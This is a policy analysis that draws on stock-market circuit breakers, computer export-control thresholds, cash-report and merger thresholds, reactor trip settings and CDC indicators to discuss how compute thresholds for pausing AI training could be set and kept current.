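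The market reached the 7% trigger four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The table uses figures from a New York Stock Exchange filing that the SEC (2021) published.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

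The exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities each time, and every S&P 500 company was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. A working group of exchanges and industry advisers concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey (*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*) that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction beforehand and would probably have been fine without the halts. Both views may be right, because the halts could have worked as planned even if the market didn't need them.

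### China's four-day rule

China used percentages from the start but chose the wrong ones. From 4 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On the first day, the index had fallen 7% by about 1:28 p.m., according to the International Business Times' *China halts stock trading after 7% slump activates circuit breaker* (2016). Three days later, the market closed after only 13 minutes, and that evening the exchanges announced they were suspending the rule, as reported in Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016).

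The thresholds were too low for such a volatile market. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, the same rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone. The regulator could have discovered this by checking the rule against the previous year's prices. Legislators can run a similar check on a proposed pause clause by counting the past training runs it would have stopped.

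It is less clear how much the rule contributed to the slump. A six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire, which gave investors a separate reason to sell. A spokesman for the regulator said the rule was not the main cause but that its negative effect had outweighed its positive effect, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*. A later study of the two days, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to a new price level and contributed to volatility.

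### Whether traders rush as a trigger nears

Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares. Their selling pushes the price towards the trigger, which makes the halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with and without a trigger. In the model, investors are less willing to hold shares that they may soon be unable to sell, so the price falls until someone else will buy them. The paper also examines trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a trigger, prices swung more, large falls became more likely and trading increased. The swings grew faster when the trigger was close. But prices tend to swing more in any falling market, so it is hard to isolate the effect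 of the trigger.

The SEC had the same difficulty when it studied the market fall of 27 October 1997. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the first trigger and then recovered about 70 points, which does not look like a magnet effect. But shares in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01% a minute in the morning, 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt, and 0.10% a minute between the two halts. Nearly all the firms said the second trigger had a strong pull, but they could not tell how much of it came from the trigger itself and how much from traders knowing that trading would end early. The SEC's staff thought a magnet effect was possible but would not draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

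Studies of more recent halts disagree. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020 and found that price movements accelerated substantially before them. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges found that traders in the United States held back from aggressive trading just before the halts that month. The American working group also saw no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because the index kept falling after the 7% halts but never reached 13%. It drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger, which the market had not reached since the current rule took effect.

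March 2020 is a poor test of the 7% trigger. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, including one after a single second on 16 March, so traders hardly had time to react to the approaching trigger. In China, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a sixfold increase in one measure of the rush when the index was about 3% from the trigger, but the study used only a small group of shares. The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest when the next halt would close the market for the day, as in October 1997 and on both days in China. In both countries the two triggers were also less than three percentage points apart, so traders knew after the first halt that the second trigger was near.

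### Developers near a compute threshold

Traders may cause unnecessary halts, but a trader cannot keep the index above a trigger by choosing not to sell. An AI developer decides how large its own training run will be, so the prospect of a pause gives it a reason to stop just short of the threshold, and it may avoid a necessary pause that way.

A developer may lose little performance by stopping just below a compute threshold. If prediction error falls in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, a developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and stopped just below 10^26 would have an error about 0.5% higher than with the full run. If it had planned 2 × 10^26, the error would be 3.5% higher. If training methods become three times as compute-efficient each year, the developer could make up for halving the run by waiting less than eight months.

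A regulator could look for this behaviour by checking whether an unusual number of runs end just below the threshold. Public estimates of training compute are too rough for this check, and a developer that stays below a reporting threshold doesn't have to tell the regulator anything. One solution is to require notification at a lower threshold, for example a third of the one that triggers a pause. The regulator would then see the runs that narrowly avoided the higher threshold as well as those that crossed it.

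Developers would be in the traders' position if one company's training run could trigger a pause for the whole industry. Each would expect a competitor to reach the limit soon and would want to finish its own largest run first. They would have a similar reason to hurry if a government announced a pause months ahead. The rush might be worse if the pause had no clear end. Traders know when a 15-minute halt will end, but if a pause lasted until regulators considered training safe, developers would not know when they could resume.

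### The rising threshold for computer exports

The export threshold was set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design, so the figure indicated raw speed but not how well the machine would do a particular job. The Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above the threshold to countries such as China, India and Russia, which the government placed in "tier 3".

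The government raised the performance thresholds for these controls in 1996 and announced plans in July 1999 to raise them again, according to the GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). The GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits the executive branch for Congress. The President announced three more increases between August 2000 and January 2002.

| Date | Threshold for countries such as China and Russia | Compared with the previous row |
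|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3.0 times as high after 5 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2 times as high after 12 months |

The threshold rose almost sevenfold in 17 months. Faster processors account for at most a doubling, since individual processors were then doubling in speed roughly every 18 months to two years. The rest came from larger machines that combined many processors. According to IT World Canada, the Bush administration expected computers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to go on sale in large numbers in early 2002, and argued that other countries would sell such systems if the United States did not.

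The administration also pointed out that buyers could link many small computers into a cluster as powerful as a supercomputer. The combined rated performance of seven machines at the August 2000 threshold would exceed the January 2002 threshold, although the cluster would be slower on many tasks because its machines would have to exchange data over a network. Even so, a limit on each computer offers little protection against someone who can buy several. A threshold on training compute avoids this problem because it counts the total across all the chips in a run.

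A computer rated at 190,000 MTOPS has a theoretical peak speed of 1.9 × 10^11 operations a second. A single H100 chip's peak speed is about 5,000 times as high, though its operations are less precise.

By 2006 the government had switched to another unit, the weighted teraflop, according to the GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). One weighted teraflop is a trillion adjusted floating-point operations per second. The adjustment counts only high-precision operations and gives vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and suit scientific calculations, three times the weight of other processors. The new unit better reflected a computer's usefulness for weapons research, but a threshold set in it also becomes outdated as computers get faster.

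### Comparing needed and available performance

The 1996 decision drew on a Stanford University study, *Building on the Basics* (1995), by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. Their test for an export threshold compares the least performance a buyer needs for a dangerous use, such as designing a weapon, with the most that anyone can buy regardless of US controls. The threshold has to lie above what anyone can buy and below what the dangerous use requires. A lower threshold would burden exporters without keeping the machines from anyone, while a higher one would let dangerous machines through. No threshold can work once freely available computers are fast enough for the dangerous use.

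The GAO thought the government had done neither half of this comparison properly. On availability, the GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study lacked evidence for its conclusion that high-performance computers were uncontrollable. Later GAO testimony, also titled *Export Controls*, said that subsidiaries of American manufacturers dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. The GAO's analysis suggested that these countries could not freely get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Just over three years later, the export-control threshold was 95 times that level.

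The figures also show that the argument is partly circular. If American companies make most of the fast computers, American export rules partly determine what foreign buyers can get. Each increase in the threshold puts more machines on the world market, and officials can then cite those machines as evidence that controls no longer work.

The GAO's complaint about dangerous uses hardly changed from year to year. The Stanford study had not assessed what countries of concern could do with the computers. Congress required the executive branch to justify each change and to assess the military uses of computers at the new level and their effect on national security. The GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) accepted that the President's report recognised the spread of clusters, but found that it did not cover all the significant military uses. In 2002, according to IT World Canada, the GAO judged the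 latest increase inadequately justified and too dependent on evidence from industry associations. In 2006, with the new unit in place, the GAO found that the President's justification still did not fully meet the legal requirements.

The policy's terms were also unclear. Officials had justified the July 1999 levels by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but the GAO could not assess the levels because officials had not clearly defined these terms and no law or regulation contained them. The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. It requires the Commission to keep its threshold in line with the "state of the art" but does not specify how to measure that.

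The higher thresholds may have been justified despite the GAO's criticism, since clusters were a real problem and the government might have reached the same numbers in a well-argued report. But it repeatedly considered which computers buyers could already get and neglected what they could do with them. If officials raise a threshold only as more powerful machines become available, it shows which machines they can still control, but it can rise past the point of danger without anyone noticing.

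### Applying the test to AI training

For AI, the two quantities are the training compute a dangerous model needs and the training compute anyone can obtain without permission. Suppose a dangerous model needs 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and a well-funded group can use 10^26 FLOP in a year without a licence, which would take about 8,000 H100s. The first is 50 times the second, so a threshold can be set between them.

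The gap closes from both sides. Better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of *a* each year, and cheaper chips let the same budget buy more by a factor of *h*:

years until the gap closes = ln(needed / available) / ln(a × h)

With h = 1.49 and a = 3, the gap closes after 2.6 years. With a = 10, it closes in less than a year and a half. For exported computers, officials mostly cited growth in the computing power buyers could get. In AI, the computing power developers need may be falling faster than the power they can get is growing, and the fall is harder to observe because developers keep their methods secret.

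When freely available computers reached the export threshold, the government raised it and stopped controlling the slower machines. This is reasonable if controls on those machines no longer achieve anything, but it gives up on preventing their dangerous use. Supporters of a hard limit on AI training would instead lower the limit and restrict the supply of chips.

The test also assumes that a buyer needs the hardware to do the dangerous work, but a group can copy a trained AI model instead of training its own. If a dangerous model became freely available, a group could obtain it with almost no training compute, and no threshold on training would pass the test.

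### What carries over to AI training

Stock-market experience supports recalibrating by formula. In 1988 the working group expected quarterly reviews, but the triggers did not change until 1997, and the exchanges then raised them by less than half of what was needed. The 1998 formula required no new decision each quarter. A compute threshold written as a fraction of the largest run would work similarly. But it would need frequent updates, because at fivefold annual growth the largest run becomes 1.5 times as large in three months.

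A percentage works for stock markets because regulators care about how far prices fall in a day, whatever the level of the index. Similarly, a fraction of the largest training run is a good measure of how close a model is to the frontier, but not of how dangerous it is.

Market regulators also use a public measure, the S&P 500. Its value changes throughout the day, so all traders can see how close the next halt is. The working group insisted on a broad index because a single traded product can jump for trivial reasons. In December 2020, a burst of orders moved the price of a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second. AI training has no comparable public measure. Each developer counts its own FLOP, often in secret, and a single test score or one company's perplexity figure is easier to distort than an index of 500 companies.

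Mistaken halts in trading and in AI training also have very different costs. At $3 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle chips cost $75,000 in 15 minutes and about $100 million in two weeks. The unnecessary trading halts of October 1997 delayed trades and caused a few losses, but everyone could trade again by the next morning. Because the harm was limited, regulators could find better thresholds by trial and error. Chen told Vereckey that intuition and trial and error had largely guided the design of circuit breakers, and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on the price level alone. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that test results should determine what happens after a training run crosses a compute threshold.

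Mistakes in export controls, like mistakes in AI training limits, can be harder to reverse than mistakes in stock-market halts. Stock-market regulators who set a trigger too high can lower it the next day, but lowering an export threshold would not bring back a computer that the government should have kept at home. Similarly, a government that sets a training limit too high may not be able to correct the mistake once others have copied a trained model's parameters.

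## Dollar thresholds, reactor trip settings and epidemic indicators

US stock exchanges left their original triggers unchanged for eight years. The US Treasury has kept its threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 since 1972, although prices have risen more than sevenfold. By contrast, US law adjusts the dollar threshold for merger notifications every year, and nuclear engineers leave room in reactor trip settings for the drift they expect between calibrations. Choosing a new case threshold would not have helped the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2022, because COVID-19 case counts were no longer a good guide to how many people would become seriously ill.

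### The $10,000 cash report

American banks, casinos and some other businesses must file a report when a customer pays in or takes out more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Investigators search these reports for signs of money laundering, tax fraud and drug trafficking. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, so the rule now covers many transactions it once left out. Among reports that list an industry, the most common are grocery and convenience stores, restaurants and bars, and petrol stations.

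Businesses filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. The total reached 21.5 million in 2025, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that collects the reports. Inflation probably explains part of the increase, and software that spots reportable transactions better than bank tellers may explain some of the rest. A $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, and one adjusted for inflation would have cut it by at least 90%.

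Investigators never open most of the reports. Of the 167 million that businesses filed between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% through FinCEN's portal. Some agencies also download reports to their own systems, but even counting those downloads, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023. These figures are a rough measure of use, because an investigator can read some details on the search page without opening a report, and a bulk download counts as access even if nobody reads the files. FinCEN's cost estimate is about $3.40 per report, whereas several banks and credit unions told GAO that they spend between $10 and $81. At 21.5 million reports a year, the annual total would be between $73 million and $1.7 billion.

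Law enforcement agencies mostly want to keep the low threshold. In GAO's survey, an estimated 76% thought a higher one would make it harder to fight crime. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) supports this view, reporting that the main subject had a cash report below $20,000 in 46% of the investigations the agency's criminal investigators opened in 2025. But the same person may also have had larger reports, and having a report did not necessarily help the investigation. FinCEN's figures imply that only about 1% of these investigations began with a cash report.

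Agencies also value the threshold because criminals try to avoid it. Splitting a deposit to stay below $10,000 is itself a crime, and banks must report customers they suspect of it. They reported more than 900,000 suspected cases a year between 2019 and 2023. These reports are a good reason to have a threshold, but a weaker reason to keep it at $10,000, since people would also split deposits to stay below $30,000.

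Congress told the Treasury to review the threshold and report back by January 2022. In September 2026 the report was overdue and the threshold was still $10,000, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. The Treasury Secretary said his department was working on an increase that would also depend on how long a bank has known its customer. Two months earlier, FinCEN's director had said officials might raise the threshold, although a related rule proposal did not do so (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A bill that would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years passed a House committee by 30 votes to 24 in January (ABA Banking Journal, 2026, *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills*).

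The only change that has taken effect is local, and it lowers the threshold. Since early 2025, FinCEN has required some businesses near the Mexican border, such as currency exchangers and cheque cashers, to report much smaller cash transactions. Under the latest order, reporting starts at $1,000 in parts of Texas and New Mexico (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). Each order lasts at most 180 days, so FinCEN must repeatedly decide whether to renew it, whereas the national threshold stays in force without renewal.

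### The merger threshold

Companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the US government and wait before completing it. Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million and, in amendments passed in 2000, ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to adjust it every year in line with gross national product. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets it at $133.9 million. That is 5.93% more than in 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026).

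The FTC must update the threshold each year. It publishes the new figures in January, and they take effect 30 days later. Companies therefore know the exact threshold, and no vote is needed to keep it up to date. However, if the original $50 million was too high or too low in 2000, the indexed figure is too.

How fast a threshold rises depends on which index it follows. Indexing to consumer prices keeps its purchasing power constant, while indexing to national output keeps it the same size relative to the economy. The merger law uses consumer prices to adjust the fees that companies pay with their notifications, and national output to adjust the deal sizes that determine which fee applies. From the original schedule to 2026, the largest fee rose by 9% and the deal sizes by 17%.

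The two indexes diverge much further over decades. US output in current dollars has grown more than twentyfold since 1972, so a cash threshold indexed to output would now be above $200,000, compared with about $73,000 if indexed to inflation. According to ABA Banking Journal, a House committee voted on the same day to index the cash threshold to inflation and several thresholds for small and medium-sized banks to output. Using different indexes makes sense if a bank's size should be judged relative to the economy and a cash payment's size relative to an ordinary person's means.

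### Choosing an index for training cost

Neither index would correct a threshold on the cost of AI training. California's SB 1047 would have adjusted its $100 million threshold for inflation, but computation gets cheaper while most other prices rise. The table shows what $100 million would become after three years under different indexes. It uses the rates from earlier sections, with methods improving threefold a year, and assumes output keeps growing at its latest rate.

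| Index | Change per year | Threshold after three years | What it keeps constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | +2.8% | $109 million | General purchasing power |
| National output | +5.9% | $119 million | Size relative to the economy |
| Price of computation | −31% | $33 million | Amount of computation |
| Cost of a given capability | −77% | $1.2 million | Capability |
| Cost of the largest training runs | +250% | $4.3 billion | Distance from the frontier |

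Adjusting the threshold for inflation would raise it, but a legislator who wants to keep covering the same amount of computation or the same capability would need to lower it. After three years, the adjusted threshold would be about 90 times too high for the same capability. Keeping up with the frontier would require raising the threshold much faster than inflation.

A legislature could index the threshold to the price of computation instead. Government statisticians publish consumer prices and national output, but figures on chip rents come mostly from private firms and can move sharply. An index based on Silicon Data's H100 rents would have raised a $100 million threshold to about $150 million between January and August 2026. That increase would have been correct, since renting the same computation cost 50% more. But a threshold indexed this way is a fixed number of FLOP converted into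 dollars, with an extra source of error, so it is easier to write the threshold in FLOP.

No statistical office publishes an index for the cost of a given capability, and estimates of efficiency gains vary too widely for a legislature to order an agency to adjust a threshold by a standard rate. The cash threshold took 51 years to lose 86% of its value. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by 86% in 22 months.

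### How engineers set a reactor trip

Nuclear engineers also have to deal with drift they cannot predict exactly. A reactor shuts down automatically, or "trips", when an instrument reading, such as pressure, reaches a set value. Engineers derive this value by working backwards from the damage they want to prevent.

They start with the safety limit, the pressure beyond which a barrier that holds in radioactive material might fail. The trip has to happen earlier, because the control rods take a few seconds to drop into the core and the pressure can keep rising in the meantime. Engineers therefore simulate the accidents that the plant must withstand and work out the highest pressure at which a shutdown can begin without breaching the safety limit. This is the analysed limit, which engineers usually call the analytical limit. An instrument may also read too low, so they set the trip lower still:

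trip setting = analysed limit − allowance for instrument error

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 155 bar and has a safety limit of 189 bar. Simulations show that the pressure stays below 189 if the shutdown begins by 170. The sensor may be wrong by 2 bar, the equipment used to calibrate it by 1 bar, and the reading may drift by 2 bar before the next calibration. Independent errors are unlikely to all reach their maximum in the same direction at once, so engineers square them, add the squares and take the square root:

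allowance = √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3 bar

The trip setting is 167 bar. These numbers are illustrative, but the method is standard. When engineers know the direction of an error, they add it in full to the combined total of the others. If this type of sensor always drifted towards reading 2 bar too low, the allowance would be √(2² + 1²) + 2, or 4.2 bar, and the setting would be 165.8 bar.

The allowance for drift depends on how long the plant waits between calibrations. Many American plants calibrate these instruments when they refuel, every 18 to 24 months. The rules let a plant exceed this interval by a quarter, so a plant on a 24-month schedule has to allow for 30 months of drift. At each calibration, technicians check the assumed drift by recording the instrument's reading before adjusting it. If the instrument has drifted more than assumed, the plant has to investigate whether it can still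 do its job.

If the trip were set too low, at 157 bar for example, ordinary fluctuations would shut the reactor down, which costs money and stresses equipment. Reactors also usually have three or four separate instruments measuring the same quantity and trip only when two of them pass the setting, so one faulty sensor can neither cause nor prevent a shutdown.

### A drift allowance for compute

The same method can produce a compute threshold. Suppose a government wants to stop training before a model acquires a dangerous capability that needs 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. That capability corresponds to the safety limit. After the main run stops, somebody could still improve the model cheaply with post-training. Heim and Koessler's lowest estimate is that this is equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, which gives an analysed limit of 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

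The next step is to allow for error. The developer's count might be off by 30%, the tolerance in the EU guidelines, and the estimate of 10^27 by a factor of two, though the error in that estimate is probably larger. Because these errors multiply, the square-root rule applies to their logarithms, which gives a combined allowance of a factor of 2.1. Without drift, the threshold would be about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

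Improvements in training methods are like a sensor that always drifts the same way. The threshold therefore has to absorb the whole gain expected before the next review. If methods improve by a factor of *a* each year and the next review is in t years:

threshold = analysed limit / (error allowance × a^t)

| Time between reviews | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.2 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
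| 6 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The thresholds for a = 3 and a = 16 differ by a factor of 28 if they are reviewed every two years, but by a factor of only 1.5 if they are reviewed every three months. A government that doesn't know how fast methods are improving can therefore protect itself by reviewing more often, without first settling the argument about the true rate.

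Reviews can also be late. If a yearly review takes place after 15 months, as the rule for reactors would allow, the threshold at a = 3 has to be 2.4 × 10^25 instead of 3.2 × 10^25. The EU's objection period alone takes several months, so a realistic allowance would cover the time needed to change the threshold as well as the time between reviews.

At each review, officials could compare the actual efficiency gain with the one they had assumed, much as technicians check an instrument before adjusting it. If they had allowed for a threefold gain over the year and found a sixfold one, the threshold would be twice as high as it should be by the end of the year. The error allowance of 2.1 would just cover that if the other estimates were right. Over two years, the same mistake would make the threshold four times as high as it should be, which exceeds the allowance.

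A safety margin has a drawback here too. At the start of a one-year interval, a threshold of 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP would stop runs of up to three times that size that the government would have allowed if methods did not improve. The threshold would also have to fall at every review, because the amount of compute that corresponds to a dangerous capability keeps shrinking. A reactor's safety limit stays the same, so technicians can return the instrument to its old setting.

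The weakest part of the calculation is its starting point. Reactor engineers can calculate how pressure rises and check parts of the calculation in experiments, but nobody can yet show that a dangerous capability needs 10^27 FLOP rather than a tenth of that. Anthropic dropped its own sixfold margin for a similar reason. The method is still useful because a government that publishes each assumption separately can later identify which one was wrong. The American laws give 10^26 with no such breakdown, so an official updating the figure would first have to guess its basis.

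### Why the CDC changed its indicator

A drift allowance helps only if the instrument still measures the right thing. Until late February 2022, the CDC based its indoor mask advice on how much COVID-19 was spreading in a county. It recommended masks for everyone if a county had at least 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, or if at least 8% of tests were positive. By then, about 95% of US counties met at least one of these thresholds.

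Case counts had by then become a poor guide to severe illness. Many people had some immunity from vaccination or an earlier infection, and the Omicron variant, which caused most infections that winter, was less likely to make people seriously ill. Many people also tested themselves at home and never reported the result. On 25 February the CDC introduced "community levels", which relied mainly on new hospital admissions of patients with COVID-19 and the share of hospital beds they occupied. More than 70% of Americans then lived in counties where the CDC no longer recommended masks for everyone indoors.

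The CDC did not just choose a higher number of cases, because the share of reported cases that led to hospital admission varied with age, vaccination, the variant in circulation and how many infections people reported. If that share falls from 5% to 1%, it takes 1,000 cases instead of 200 to produce 10 admissions. A regulator could multiply the threshold by five to correct for this, but only if the share had fallen equally everywhere and then stayed the same. One county with 500 cases per 100,000 people might have had a crowded hospital while another with the same rate did not.

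Hospital data also had drawbacks. Some patients tested positive after going to hospital for something else, and admissions rise later than infections because people usually need hospital care only some time after they catch the virus. The CDC therefore kept cases as a secondary measure. A county with 12 new admissions per 100,000 people in a week was normally at the medium level, but it moved to the high level if it also had at least 200 new cases per 100,000. More cases meant more admissions were likely to follow, so the CDC issued its strongest advice sooner.

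A pause clause could combine compute and capability tests in the same way. A developer might have to stop if a model scored 80% on a test of dangerous abilities, or 60% if the training run had used more than 10^26 FLOP. High compute alone would not stop training, but it would lower the score that does, because the tests are more likely to have missed something in a more powerful model.

The CDC kept using the older transmission measure for hospitals and nursing homes, where the spread of infection mattered even if most people recovered easily. Whether a measure is suitable can therefore depend on what it is used for.

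### A wrong number or a wrong measure

A threshold can fail because its number is wrong or because it uses the wrong measure. A regulator can check which by ranking past cases by the measure and looking for a cut-off that would have separated the cases that matter from the rest. If there is one, but at a different value than before, recalibrating the threshold will help. If the two kinds of case are mixed together at every value, the regulator needs to replace the measure or add another.

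The $10,000 threshold for cash reports seems to have both problems. Inflation has made it too low, and the amount of cash is a poor guide to which reports investigators use. GAO found that in 2023 they accessed 3.4% of reports above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below. The type of business made more difference. Investigators accessed 9.8% of reports from currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar firms, against 2.7% of those from banks. The rate was 52% for reports that named more than 50 people or businesses, though these turn up in more searches, and some officials said they often produced false matches. Raising the threshold to $30,000 would save much paperwork without making the remaining reports much more useful. The Treasury's idea of considering how long a bank has known a customer would add a measure other than the amount of cash.

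Better pretraining methods mainly make a compute threshold too high, because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Lowering the threshold can compensate. Distillation, reinforcement learning and extra inference compute come closer to making training compute the wrong measure, because two models with the same training compute can then have very different abilities. For example, any training-compute threshold low enough to cover GPT-5 would also have covered the weaker GPT-4.5.

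A larger allowance can make up for a loose measure, up to a point. If the allowance for post-training is 20 times, Heim and Koessler's highest estimate, instead of five, every threshold calculated above falls to a quarter of its value. The threshold for a yearly review at a = 3 would be about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the EU's, and a pause clause would apply to dozens of models that already exist. If the allowance has to be that large, a limit based on capability tests or perplexity is probably worth the extra effort.

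### How the designs compare

| Design | What drifts | Who corrects it | How often | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash report | The value of a dollar | The Treasury or Congress | Not since 1972 | Millions of reports that nobody opens |
| Merger notification | The size of the economy | The FTC, by formula | Every year | An up-to-date number that follows the wrong index |
| Reactor trip | The instrument's reading | Plant technicians | Usually every 18 to 24 months | A late shutdown, or needless ones |
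| CDC mask advice | The link between cases and severe illness | The CDC | No fixed schedule | Warnings almost everywhere, whatever the state of the hospitals |
| Compute threshold with a drift allowance | The compute needed for a capability | A regulator | Every 3 to 12 months | A dangerous run just below the threshold |

Some of these failures are easier to notice than others. Banks know exactly how many cash reports they file and have lobbied for years to file fewer, yet the threshold has not moved. When a compute threshold meant to mark danger becomes too lax, developers have less to report and little reason to complain, and the regulator never hears about the runs it is missing. Such a rule needs a review date set in advance, so that review does not depend on anyone asking for it. Like the border orders, the threshold could expire unless officials renew it, but a lower threshold would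 then replace it automatically.
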